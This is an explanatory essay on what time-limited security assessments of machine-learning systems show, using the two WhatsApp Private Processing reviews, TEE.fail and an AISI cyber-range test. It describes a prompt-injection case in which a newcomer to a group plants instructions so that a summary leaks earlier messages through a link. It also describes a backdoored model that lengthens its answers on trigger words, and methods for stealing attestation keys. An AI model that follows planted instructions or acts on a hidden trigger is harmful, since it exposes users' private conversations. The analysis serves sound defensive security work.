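# What a time-limited security assessment of a machine-learning system can and cannot show

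## What a time-limited security assessment tests and what its result claims

A security assessment is a limited search for security faults in a computer system. The assessors study the system's design, read its code, try to break into it, or combine these methods. They report each fault as a "finding", with a rating of how serious it is. Before the work starts, the client and the assessors agree on a scope (the components, access and threats it covers) and a time box (the amount of working time the assessors will spend). The assessors stop when the time runs out, even if they are still finding faults.

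Companies have long bought time-limited security assessments for ordinary software. They now also buy them for machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes partly from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Some companies publish the report, and customers and journalists then read it as evidence that the product is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on choices the client and the assessors made before and during the work.

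Outsiders can follow those choices closely for one service, a feature of Meta's messaging app WhatsApp that summarises private messages. In 2025 Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine it independently of each other. Trail of Bits' findings are in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group's are in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

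### How the WhatsApp service handles a message

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them. Summarizing messages with a large language model, a program trained to predict text, can weaken that privacy. These models often run on servers, and whoever runs a server can normally read what users send to it. In April 2025 Meta described a system meant to solve this problem, called Private Processing. It runs the model on Meta's own machines, in an environment that even Meta's engineers are not meant to be able to access.

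The user taps a button to summarise a batch of messages. The app packages the messages' text, oldest first, with each sender's display name, a random identifier and the phone's country setting; photos and recordings stay on the phone. The app also needs an anonymous credential, a token showing that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the user. Meta issues each client a limited number of these a day, which stops anyone from flooding the service. Finally, the app gets an encryption key for Meta's gateway from Fastly, an outside company.

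The request then travels through a relay, which Fastly also runs. The relay receives the user's internet address but cannot read the request, which it forwards without the address. Meta's gateway then removes one layer of encryption, leaving another that only the phone and the next machine can open. This hides the user's identity from Meta as long as Meta and Fastly do not pool their records.

That next machine, the Orchestrator, runs in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature meant to shield running code and data even from the machine's operator. The Orchestrator is a virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside the real one. An AMD processor encrypts its memory so that the host's software cannot read it. The Orchestrator sends the messages to a second shielded machine, where a language model writes the summary on an NVIDIA graphics processor. A third machine runs another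 model that checks whether the summary complies with Meta's standards. The summary then returns to the phone by the route the request took, and the service is designed not to keep a copy.

A Meta engineer could set up a machine with valid keys and a doctored program that copies every message, and encryption alone would not reveal this to the phone. Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of which software it is running, is meant to rule this out. A small separate processor on the AMD chip computes a hash of the virtual machine's software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It signs this hash together with a fingerprint of the key that secures the connection. The app checks the signature against AMD's root key, which is built into the app. It also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has signed the same software hash as one that Meta has put on record.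 If either check fails, the app closes the connection before sending any message. The Orchestrator checks the two machines behind it in the same way.

Attestation shows that the connection is to a known piece of software, but not that the software is sound. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that the check establishes "only that some recognized firmware is in use, not that it is zero-defect". In the version that the assessors first saw, it also did not establish whose machine was running the software. It accepted any genuine AMD chip, including one that an attacker had bought and tampered with.

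### The two assessments

Six Trail of Bits consultants worked 12 engineer-weeks between 3 and 28 February 2025. They spent two of those weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure as Meta had deployed it in its internal network, and four on the code of the summary feature. They came back in April and May for five engineer-days to check Meta's repairs. Hess and colleagues list 28 findings: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational, the lowest grade. By the end of the second visit, Meta had resolved 16 findings, partly resolved 4 and left 8 open. It had resolved 6 of the 8 high-severity findings and partly resolved the other 2.

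Staff from NCC Group's cryptography, hardware and machine-learning teams spent 115 person-days on the assessment in the first half of 2025. They reported 21 findings and rated 3 medium, 14 low and 4 informational. Meta fixed 16, and a fix for one more was still in development. Meta accepted the other 4 as risks and chose not to fix them.

At five days to the week, NCC Group had nearly twice the time, reported fewer faults and rated none of them high. Those counts don't show that the teams disagreed about the service's safety. Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty of attack separately, while NCC Group combines both into one score. For instance, both teams noticed that the app did not compare the firmware version a chip reported with the version on the chip's certificate, so a chip with old, vulnerable firmware could pass for an up-to-date one. Trail of Bits rated this high severity and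 high difficulty, while NCC Group rated it high impact and low exploitability, and low overall.

Both teams call their work time-boxed. Hess and colleagues say that readers should therefore not treat their findings as "a comprehensive list" of the system's faults. Bakos Lang and colleagues go further, writing, "Even with more time, no such review could ever be exhaustive."

### The parts of a machine-learning system

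A component is any part that someone can change separately. A machine-learning system has all the components of an ordinary online service and several of its own. Between them, the two teams reported faults in most kinds of component.

| Component | In the WhatsApp service | Example of a reported fault | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers, learned in training, that turn input into output | Llama 3 8B Instruct for summaries; a private Meta model for the final check | The server loaded weights from a type of file that can run code | Hess and colleagues |
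| Prompts: standing instructions that accompany the user's text | Templates for long conversations, short conversations and the final check | The recorded fingerprint ignored file names, so an insider could rename files unnoticed | Hess and colleagues |
| Serving software: the programs that take requests and run the model | The Orchestrator and the model servers | The main service ran with full administrator rights | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
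| Libraries: ready-made code that other programs use | PyTorch, OpenSSL, Mbed TLS and many more | OpenSSL and Mbed TLS were old versions with publicly known vulnerabilities | Hess and colleagues |
| Data: the training material and whatever arrives in use | The batch of private messages | A group member could plant instructions for the model in a message | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
| Connected tools: functions that the model can call | None that give access to anything sensitive | None | – |
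| Hardware and its firmware | AMD processors, NVIDIA H100 graphics processors | The model servers did not verify the graphics processor's attestation | Hess and colleagues |

The planted instructions are an example of prompt injection, text placed in a language model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the users' messages as one block of text, with no firm boundary between them. Someone can join a WhatsApp group without seeing its earlier messages, but when an existing member asks for a summary, the model reads those messages together with the newcomer's. The newcomer could therefore post a message telling the model to include a link in the summary and write secrets from the earlier conversation into the link's address. A member who tapped the link would send those secrets to the newcomer's server.

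Meta responded by stopping the app from turning anything in a summary into a clickable link. The model is as easy to manipulate as before. Bakos Lang and colleagues regard that weakness as common to all language models of the time, and they treat safety training and filters as extra layers of defence that no one should rely on as a barrier. Since someone can almost certainly manipulate the model, it is more useful for an assessor to find out what the rest of the system would let a manipulated model do.

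Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Meta's servers first loaded weights from files in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain a program that runs when the file is loaded. Hess and colleagues point out that attackers have learned to disguise such programs. Meta closed that route by switching to serving software that does not load pickle files, but a safer file format does not protect against unwanted behavior the model has learned. The same team describe a model trained to give much longer answers whenever a message contains certain words. Encryption hides the content of an answer but not its length, so someone watching the network could identify the users who had written those words. The team rated this issue low, and Meta left it unresolved.

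### Reading the design, reading the code, attacking the system

In a design review, the assessors work mainly from documents, diagrams and conversations with the engineers. They ask whether the system would meet its goals if every part worked as intended. For example, in the version that NCC Group examined, the app still fetched the gateway's encryption key from Meta rather than Fastly. If Meta had given one user a unique key configuration, it could have recognised that user's requests at its gateway, even though the relay hid the user's address. This attack requires no coding error, because the flaw is in who supplies the key. By 11 April 2025 Fastly was distributing signed key files, so Meta could no longer send a special one to a chosen user.

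Code reviewers look for places where the program departs from what its designers meant. Meta's design document said that the app should accept Cloudflare's signed record of a software version only if the record was recent. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the code and found that it never checked the date in the record. An attacker who gained control of a server could therefore have kept running an old version with a known hole. Every phone would have accepted that version until Meta changed the app, and such a change can take up to three months to reach users. Someone who read only the design would have missed the flaw, because the design was correct on this point.

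Attack testing means running the system and trying to make it fail. When one of the shielded machines starts up, a small program checks that the private files, such as weights and prompts, match their recorded fingerprints. Hess and colleagues altered a file and started the machine. The checking program printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. Someone reading the configuration could easily have missed this, because it contained a line meant to make the main service depend on the check. The tool that built the machine's software image ignored the section containing that line. After Meta fixed this, the team found that the main service no longer started when the check failed.

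The methods overlap, and few assessments give them equal weight. NCC Group's team mostly read source code. Trail of Bits ran more attacks. Some used a modified hypervisor, the host program that controls virtual machines, because the team was most concerned about a malicious host.

### The form of the claim

The result of any such assessment is a claim that particular assessors, with particular access and a set amount of time, found certain faults in a given environment, on given versions and against given threats. NCC Group's claim is roughly that specialists from three teams, with access to Meta's source code and engineers, made 21 findings in 115 person-days. They worked from a snapshot of the code taken at the start, did some testing in development environments, and did not consider supply-chain attacks in depth. Trail of Bits calls the largest part of its work a "point-in-time assessment",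 so the claim should also include the date.

Summaries tend to drop these terms. Meta wrote that with Private Processing no one, "including Meta and WhatsApp", can access the messages. Hess and colleagues wrote that they "did not find any indication" that Meta could access user data during processing on the servers. Meta's claim covers everything anyone could ever do to the service, while theirs covers what they found in four weeks in February. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote more firmly that their reading of the source code "confirmed" that the software keeps user data private. But they made their evaluation conditional on sound repairs to the faults they had found, and said earlier that the launched code might differ from the code they had read. "Confirmed" here means that they looked and, once Meta had made its repairs, knew of nothing in the software that contradicted the claim.

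Even a description of how the system works can depend on who looked and when. Hess and colleagues report validating that Meta must register approved code in a public append-only ledger, a record that allows entries to be added but not removed. Bakos Lang and colleagues saw signed files on a server that Cloudflare ran and concluded that the system did not appear to use such a ledger. They told Meta that its terminology was slightly misleading. The code may have changed between the two assessments, or one team may have used the term more loosely. A reader of only one report would have had no reason to doubt it on this point.

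A little probability shows why "no fault found" is weaker than "no fault exists". Let *p* be the chance, before the work starts, that the system contains a fault of some particular kind, and *d* the chance that the assessors would find it if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance that the fault is there all the same is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* is one half and *d* is 70%, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to about 23%. If *d* is 20%, the chance falls only to about 44%. If that kind of fault was outside the scope, *d* is close to zero and a clean result changes almost nothing. Nobody knows *d* precisely for a real assessment, but it rises with the assessors' time, access and skill, so a report that leaves those out gives readers little basis for estimating *d*.

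One successful attack is enough to demonstrate a fault, however many other attempts fail. Hess and colleagues wrote a false hardware description and had the host pass it to one of the shielded machines at startup. This placed a value of their choice at a memory address of their choice inside that machine. Attestation did not measure the description, so a phone would not have detected the attack. The attack showed that the host could tamper with the machine it was supposed to be shut out of.

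However, the team demonstrated only the write to memory, not the theft of user data that they reasoned could follow from it. Their demonstration also applies only to the configuration they attacked. Meta later replaced the startup software and brought the hardware description under attestation, and Hess and colleagues marked the fault as resolved.

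## Choosing which threats to leave out

Hess and colleagues found the attack through the hardware description because they had decided beforehand to treat Meta's own host software as hostile. A team that trusted the host would have had no reason to feed a false description to a shielded machine. Assessors decide which threats to exclude before they test anything. Someone who reads only the list of findings cannot tell an attack that nobody tried from one that the team tried and could not carry out, because neither appears there.

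### Common exclusions and the reasons for them

A client can permit attacks only on systems it controls. Meta could give the two firms access to its code and test machines, but a team that wanted to break into Fastly's live relay would also have needed Fastly's permission, and attacking without it would be illegal in most countries. Assessors therefore often exclude outside suppliers and assume that they behave well.

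Assessors may leave out a threat because testing it would hurt people. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods or crashes a service until nobody can use it, so a realistic test on a live system would cause the same damage. Testing social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving up passwords or access, would require assessors to deceive employees who never agreed to take part. Assessors can often skip the harmful step and still study what would follow from it. Hess and colleagues assumed that an outside attacker already had the credentials of Meta employees who could deploy code. This let them study what the attacker could do to the service, but not how easily someone could steal the credentials.

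Bakos Lang and colleagues had another reason for leaving out the service's availability. Meta, Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD, NVIDIA and various internet providers can each interrupt the service, but an interruption would stop it for everyone rather than for one targeted user. None of the assurances from Meta that the team was evaluating covered availability.

Security assessments often exclude physical attacks on processors because testing them is expensive and takes specialist skill. The attacker has to open the machine, and may need to disturb the chip's power supply at exactly the right moment or tap the wires to its memory. A test requires hardware specialists, instruments and machines that the client can do without. Bakos Lang and colleagues worked remotely, so they could not have run one.

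No team can imitate a well-resourced government in 12 engineer-weeks. Hess and colleagues instead considered some powers such an attacker might have, including the ability to reroute internet traffic and the legal authority to demand data. They kept rerouting in scope and warned that someone could record the service's encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. They left out collusion between Fastly and Meta, although a government that could compel both companies to hand over records might achieve the same result.

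Assessments often leave out two threats to the model itself, training-data poisoning and theft of weights. Poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A team that receives only the finished weights cannot inspect that data, and the company that trained the model may not be the client. Theft matters only if the weights are secret. Anyone can download the Llama model that writes WhatsApp's summaries, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing it, but the model that checks the summaries is private to Meta. Hess and colleagues kept in scope both the leaking of private weights and the planting of malicious ones.

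Companies often exclude insiders as well, since employees need access to do their jobs. Excluding them from the WhatsApp assessment would have defeated its purpose, because the service's main promise is that Meta's staff cannot read the messages. Hess and colleagues therefore assumed that Meta engineers could change the code, control the build system, administer the host machines and walk into the data centres.

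### What the two WhatsApp teams left out

Hess and colleagues list seven attack scenarios as out of scope and, separately, four limits on what they covered. They attribute the four limits to the time box and suggest that those parts may need another review. For the seven scenarios they give two possible explanations: either Meta's system makes no technical attempt to stop the attack, or something outside the review stops it. The first would leave a user much worse off, but the team did not say which explanation applies to each scenario.

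The table lists all eleven exclusions, with the two on physical attacks merged, and shows how the other team treated each subject. Only Bakos Lang and colleagues made the exclusions in the last two rows.

| Threat or part of the system | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets app stores to give different users different versions of WhatsApp | Out of scope | Out of scope, as a risk to all of WhatsApp |
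| Specialised physical attacks on processors in Meta's data centres | Out of scope; no physical tests | Judged improbable, provided that the service uses only Meta's own processors |
| Fastly staff help Meta or an intruder to identify users | Out of scope | Assumed that this would not happen |
| Cloudflare staff and Meta engineers together sign a false software record | Out of scope, though a Cloudflare employee acting alone was in scope | Assumed that this would not happen |
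| A chip maker plants a weakness in its hardware or firmware | Out of scope | Did not consider the hardware supply chain |
| Someone steals AMD's or NVIDIA's root signing key | Out of scope | Did not review how suppliers manage their keys |
| A WhatsApp user attempts prompt injection | Out of scope | Examined; one finding |
| Fastly's and Cloudflare's software; AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers | Did not review | Did not review the suppliers' services |
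| Planned additions: stronger host protection, log filtering, containers inside the shielded machines | Did not review | Reviewed the containers and the logging |
| The open-source software that runs the Llama model | No comprehensive analysis | Outside code out of scope, apart from a check for outdated versions |
| Loss of availability | In scope | Out of scope |
| An insider slips malicious code into the build | In scope | Did not consider in depth |

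Meta paid for two independent reviews, but neither team tested whether Fastly or Cloudflare would stay honest, or whether AMD and NVIDIA had kept their root keys safe. Because both teams excluded these threats, the second review added no evidence about them. Bakos Lang and colleagues did point out that users have little protection against dishonesty by Fastly or Cloudflare. Both companies have contracts with Meta but no contractual duty to WhatsApp's users, who ultimately depend on the companies' concern for their reputations.

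A review can leave a part out of scope and still consider how its failure would affect the rest of the system. Hess and colleagues did not look for ways to attack the app stores or the chip makers themselves, but they did ask how a failure there would affect the parts they were reviewing.

### How scope changed the findings

Prompt injection is the clearest difference between the two lists. Bakos Lang and colleagues included it and reported that a newcomer to a group could make a summary leak earlier messages through a link. They rated the impact high but the exploitability and overall risk low, and on 22 April 2025 they confirmed that Meta had fixed it. Hess and colleagues, who had examined the same feature in February, reported no such fault among their 28 findings.

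The wording of the exclusion probably mattered. Hess and colleagues excluded prompt injection by a user who wanted to get past the model's safety rules or reveal its standing instructions. Those attacks would embarrass Meta but would not expose anyone's conversation. Neither the exclusion nor the list of in-scope threats mentions the threat most relevant to WhatsApp's users, which is a group member who plants instructions to steal other people's messages.

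Even a team that had prompt injection in scope could have underestimated it. In their general analysis of the model, Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that the worst outcome was an incorrect summary, because the model had no access to any sensitive function. The leak needed no such access, because it worked through the app's clickable links. The researchers also warned that the threat would grow if the service began to accept images, since an attacker outside the group could hide instructions in one and wait for a member to share it.

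Hess and colleagues, unlike Bakos Lang and colleagues, had insiders who tamper with the software build in scope. They reported as a high-severity fault that outsiders could not rebuild the shielded machines' software from its source code and check that the result matched what Meta was running. Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed the same gap and recommended reproducible builds, but did not make it a finding. The teams also differed in staff, dates and working time, so scope may not fully explain why they reported the gap differently.

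### A physical attack that neither AMD nor the assessors covered

Meta asked Bakos Lang and colleagues to evaluate an assurance that user data is not accessible to Meta's staff, "not even to those with administrator privileges or physical access to the systems". Hess and colleagues excluded specialised physical attacks on the processors in Meta's data centres, and noted that AMD's technology does not defend against them. Both teams' final reports are dated 26 August 2025, and about two months later university researchers published a physical attack on this kind of hardware.

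In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the data passing between processor and memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The team built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, and it worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

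The recorded data is encrypted, but whenever the processor writes the same data to the same place in memory, the encrypted result is the same. An attacker who has learned what a few values look like when encrypted can recognise them later without breaking the encryption.

The researchers used this to steal signing keys. In ECDSA, a widely used signature method, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k* for each signature and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program prepares a table of multiples of the point. It then goes through *k* a few bits at a time and fetches the table entry that those bits point to. The researchers made a dictionary of the encrypted table entries, watched which entries the program fetched, and so read off *k* piece by piece. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

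*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *z* comes from the signed message, *n* is a public constant of the curve and *d* is the private key. Anyone who knows *k* can rearrange this to get the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*.

Chuang and colleagues attacked an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and extracted a key used to prove that its processor is genuine. With that key, they could forge attestations for software running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting a report from a graphics processor in a different computer.

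Their result on AMD, whose processors WhatsApp uses, was narrower. They took signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a shielded virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, but they do not report taking AMD's attestation key. A feature of these processors called ciphertext hiding stops the host's software from seeing even the encrypted memory, but someone with a device on the memory wires can still see the encrypted data. Hess and colleagues had recommended that the WhatsApp app require this feature, and Meta had replied that its current software did not support it.

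Chuang and colleagues did not attack WhatsApp. To use their method against one of its servers, an attacker would have to get physical access to the machine, fit the interposer and take control of the host's operating-system kernel. The attacker would also have to adapt the method, because in the code that Bakos Lang and colleagues read, the shielded machines identified themselves with a key for RSA, a different signature method. Taking control of the kernel would be hard for an outsider but easier for a Meta engineer who already administers the hosts. The main protection against that engineer is whatever keeps people from opening the machines.

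In response, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of the technology. Intel, the other main maker of these processors, took the same position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. An earlier Intel design avoided the weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

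In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is exactly what these processors are supposed to guard against. AMD and Intel could answer that they had already publicly excluded such attacks. Chuang and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the processors are used. The manufacturers expect the data-centre operator to keep attackers away from the machines, while many customers buy the processors so that nobody has to trust the operator. In WhatsApp's case the operator is Meta, which the design is supposed to shut out. AMD left protection against physical attacks to the operator, and the assessors did not test Meta's protections, even though Meta had promised users that they would not need to trust it.

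### Accepting only processors in Meta's custody

An attacker might not need to enter Meta's data centre. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes a cheap attack that briefly disturbs an AMD processor's power supply to extract the key the processor uses to sign attestations. The attacker can buy a processor and use its key to impersonate a protected machine somewhere else.

According to Hess and colleagues, keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those processors. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that AMD could not revoke an individual chip's certificate. As long as the WhatsApp app accepted any genuine AMD processor, locks on Meta's server rooms gave no protection against an attacker with a key from someone else's chip. The attacker would still have needed a foothold in Meta's network, because the phone encrypts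 each request for Meta's gateway.

Both teams therefore advised Meta to make the app check which individual processor it was communicating with. Hess and colleagues wanted Meta to issue each approved machine a certificate containing its processor's serial number, and to publish the list. The app would refuse any processor without a certificate. An attacker could then no longer use a purchased chip and would have to attack a machine that Meta was guarding.

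A list of serial numbers does not stop an insider who can reach an approved machine, so the team also recommended physical protection:

- Security staff, with outside reviewers, inspect new hardware on arrival, watch its installation and seal the locked enclosure with numbered tamper-evident seals.
- The machine keeps its certificate's private key only in working memory, and a switch cuts the power if anyone opens the enclosure, which erases the key.
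- Machine certificates expire after about 24 hours, and the certificates for phone connections after about one hour.
- Meta uses only Zen 4 processors or later, because researchers had published cheap power attacks on the two generations before that.

By the time of the final reports, Meta was publishing fingerprints of its processors' certificates in an external log, which it considered sufficient protection. It also recorded each machine's hardware identity at first enrollment to detect later changes. Hess and colleagues marked the issue as only partly resolved because neither measure proves that a processor had not been tampered with before Meta enrolled it. Meta said that a future design would let others verify each machine's identity cryptographically. After TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues similarly advised letting users accept only particular processors known to be in physically secure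 places.

A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report faults, would do little to close this gap. Hess and colleagues urged Meta to help bounty researchers run its software images on rented cloud machines. They could then look for faults in the software, but the researchers would learn nothing about the seals and locks in Meta's buildings.

### Whether exclusions make an assessment hollow

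The WhatsApp assessments arguably left out the threats that matter most. The two teams did not test collusion, physical attacks or a stolen root key, which a government or a determined insider might well choose. The client also helps choose the scope and has a reason to prefer threats that its product can withstand. Judgements about which attacks are too difficult can quickly become outdated. Bakos Lang and colleagues played down physical attacks on the processor partly because such attacks require custom tools and advanced skills. A few months later, a hobbyist could carry out a different kind of physical attack.

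The usual argument for a narrow scope, that it lets assessors go deeper, holds only under certain conditions. Suppose a team has 12 weeks, each of 12 threats hides one fault, and each week spent on a threat gives a 20% chance of finding its fault if nobody has found it yet. If the team spends four weeks on each of three threats, it finds 3 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 1.8 faults on average. If it spends one week on each of the 12, it finds 2.4 on average. Spreading the work is better in this simplified example because the early weeks on any threat are the most productive.

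Now suppose that each threat takes a week of preparation before testing can begin. The team that covers 12 threats finds nothing, while the team that covers three still finds about 1.5 faults. Covering fewer threats in more depth is better when an attack takes a lot of preparation.

The attack through the hardware description was of this kind. Hess and colleagues needed a modified host program and altered startup files to act as a hostile host, and they also tested the boundary between the host and the shielded machines with large amounts of automatically generated input. A day's work on each item in the table would probably not have uncovered the attack. By contrast, trying some planted instructions on a summariser takes little preparation, so excluding prompt injection saved the team little time.

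Excluding the physical tests was reasonable too, and Hess and colleagues still considered physical attacks. They asked what an attacker could do with a key stolen from a shielded machine and found, without needing a laboratory, that the app would accept the same attestation repeatedly. One successful theft would have let the attacker impersonate the service from then on. Meta changed the system so that each attestation includes a random value from the phone, which makes an old one useless.

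But the sceptic is right about the remaining gap. Meta's assurance covers people with physical access to the machines, and neither team tested whether someone with the right tools could defeat the protection. Users could reasonably rely on the assessments for evidence about hostile host software, but they had only the teams' reasoning about physical attacks by a skilled person. Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews with narrower scopes, including one on side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. A series of narrow reviews can cover a wide range of threats if somebody keeps track of what each one left out.

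### A record for each exclusion

A short record for each excluded threat can show who is dealing with it and when the decision to exclude it might stop being reasonable. The phrase "physical attacks are out of scope" includes neither. The table gives an example record for the physical attack, as it could have been written when the two teams' final reports came out.

| Field | Entry for the physical attack |
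|---|---|
| Threat | A person with access to a server in Meta's data centre opens it and uses fault injection or a device on the memory wires to read messages or steal a key |
| Reason for leaving it out | AMD's technology does not claim to resist such attacks; a test needs hardware specialists and machines that Meta can afford to lose |
| Who covers it | Meta, through the physical security of its data centres. AMD does not cover it, and neither assessment tested Meta's protection |
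| Assumption | The app accepts only processors in Meta's custody, nobody tampered with them before or after installation, and the people guarding them do not help the attacker |
| Events that reopen it | A cheaper or easier attack on a processor generation in use; an attack that no longer needs physical access; a broken seal; an unknown processor in the log |

The threat entry should name the attacker, the access and the harm as well as the technique. If the WhatsApp exclusion for prompt injection had done this, someone might have noticed that it did not mention the theft of other people's messages. The entry for who covers the threat should name a party that has agreed to cover it. If no party has, the entry can say "nobody", which is more useful than naming a supplier that has publicly declined.

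An assumption is useful only if someone can check it. Meta can check whether the app rejects a processor that is not on its list, but "physical attacks are impractical" is a matter of opinion. In the record above, the first part of the assumption was still in doubt in August 2025. In April, Bakos Lang and colleagues had marked the processor check as not fixed. Meta later added a public log that let outsiders look for suspicious processors after the fact. In such a case, the record should name the person responsible for the missing check and the date it is due.

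Someone, usually at the client, also needs to be responsible for watching for the reopening events, because the assessors will have moved on to other work. For this record, TEE.fail would have been such an event in October 2025, since it made an attack on the memory wires far cheaper. The sensible response would have been to check the seals and access logs, find out whether the attack worked on the processors in use, and bring forward the work on machine certificates. The client would not have had to shut the service down.

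A more serious event followed in May 2026, a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors described in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). Milan is one of the two older generations that Hess and colleagues had advised Meta to avoid. The attack runs the attacker's code on the small security processor inside the chip, then reads out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Each key depends on the seed and the firmware version, so someone who has the seed can probably produce keys for later versions too, and a firmware update would not restore trust in that chip.

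An exclusion that covers only physical attacks no longer covers the theft of attestation keys from Milan processors. A service that still accepts these processors should either remove them from its approved list or bring key theft back into scope.

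## Testing in staging and carrying the result over to production

Once the client and the assessors have agreed which threats to test, the assessors usually work in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing, because an attack on production, the live system, could hurt real users. Their findings apply to production only where the two systems behave alike, and they are never exactly alike. Both WhatsApp teams had to use staging at first because they started work before the service launched.

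### What a staging copy can get wrong

Differences between staging and production can mislead testers by hiding a fault that users would meet or by showing one that production would stop. This table gives invented examples for a model that reads messages and can use a few tools.

| Difference | How staging can hide a real fault | How staging can show a fault that production would stop |
|---|---|---|
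| Data | Testers use short, invented chats, so they never see how the model handles a long real one | The test data includes a password that no live system accepts |
| Traffic | The tester sends one request at a time, so two users' answers never get mixed up | A flood crashes the only test server, while production would spread it over many |
| Hardware | The live chips are an older model with a known weakness | The test chip lacks a protection that the live ones have |
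| Permissions | The live service can delete files, but its test copy cannot | The test copy runs with administrator rights that the live service lacks |
| Safeguards | Staging has a stricter filter than production | Staging has no filter |
| Logging | Only production writes messages to a crash log that staff can read | Staging keeps full messages to help engineers find errors |
| Connected tools | A dummy email tool sends nothing, so nobody notices that the real one forwards attachments | A dummy payment tool approves every transfer, while the real one asks the user first |
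| Human monitoring | Engineers watch the test closely and stop an attack that nobody would notice at night | Nobody reads the alerts, while live security staff would cut the attacker off |

Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that each WhatsApp model ran on a single NVIDIA graphics processor, so there was no traffic between processors to intercept. They warned that a later version spread over several processors might be vulnerable to someone with physical access, because the link between the processors carries unencrypted data.

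The choice of test phone could also matter. In the code the team read, the Android app sent photo and video captions along with text messages, while the iPhone app sent only text messages. A tester who tried prompt injection only from an iPhone would not have learned whether instructions in a caption could reach the model.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines AI models, shows how many such differences there can be. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, and set language models to break into it. In results published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The test assessed what the models could do to a network, but the network was still a staging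 copy.

Several differences from a live network made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside. The network had automatic protection on its machines but nobody to respond to an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and a live security team would have had that long to notice the attack.

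Other differences made the test harder. AISI gave the models no internet access, so they could not download tools. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

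Some differences between the test and real company networks would raise the success rate and others would lower it, so no single adjustment can turn 12 out of 12 into a rate for real companies. Haigh said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some share of British company networks unaided. AISI plans to correct the starting point by testing models from both outside and inside the network, which will at least separate the effect of the router from that of the other differences.

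### Why identical weights can give different answers

Engineers can copy permissions and filters if they take enough care. Copying a language model's behaviour is harder, because two servers with identical weights may answer the same question differently.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token it computes a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Each score comes from adding up thousands of numbers, and a computer has to round as it adds. Many models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 256, but from there to 512 it can hold only the even ones. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

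(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the top line, 257 is exactly halfway between two numbers the format can hold, and the rounding rule lowers it to 256. This happens twice, so both ones are lost.

Suppose an attacker asks a model for something forbidden, and the model is choosing between "Yes" and "No" as its first word. The score for "Yes" is 256 + 1 + 1 − 128, and the score for "No" is 129. A chip that adds from left to right gets 128 for "Yes", so the model answers "No". A chip that adds the two ones first gets 130, so the model answers "Yes". Dividing every number by 128 makes the scores look more realistic and doesn't change either answer. "Yes" then scores 1 on the first chip and about 1.016 on the second, while "No" scores about 1.008.

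Real chips usually keep extra digits while they add, so the errors are smaller than in this example and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

The order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. A chip splits a long sum among many small processing units, and the split may be different for a batch of fifty than for a batch of one. The same input can therefore produce different answers for a tester alone on a staging server and a user on a busy live one. Companies also compress models by storing the weights in fewer bits, which changes the weights as well as the rounding.

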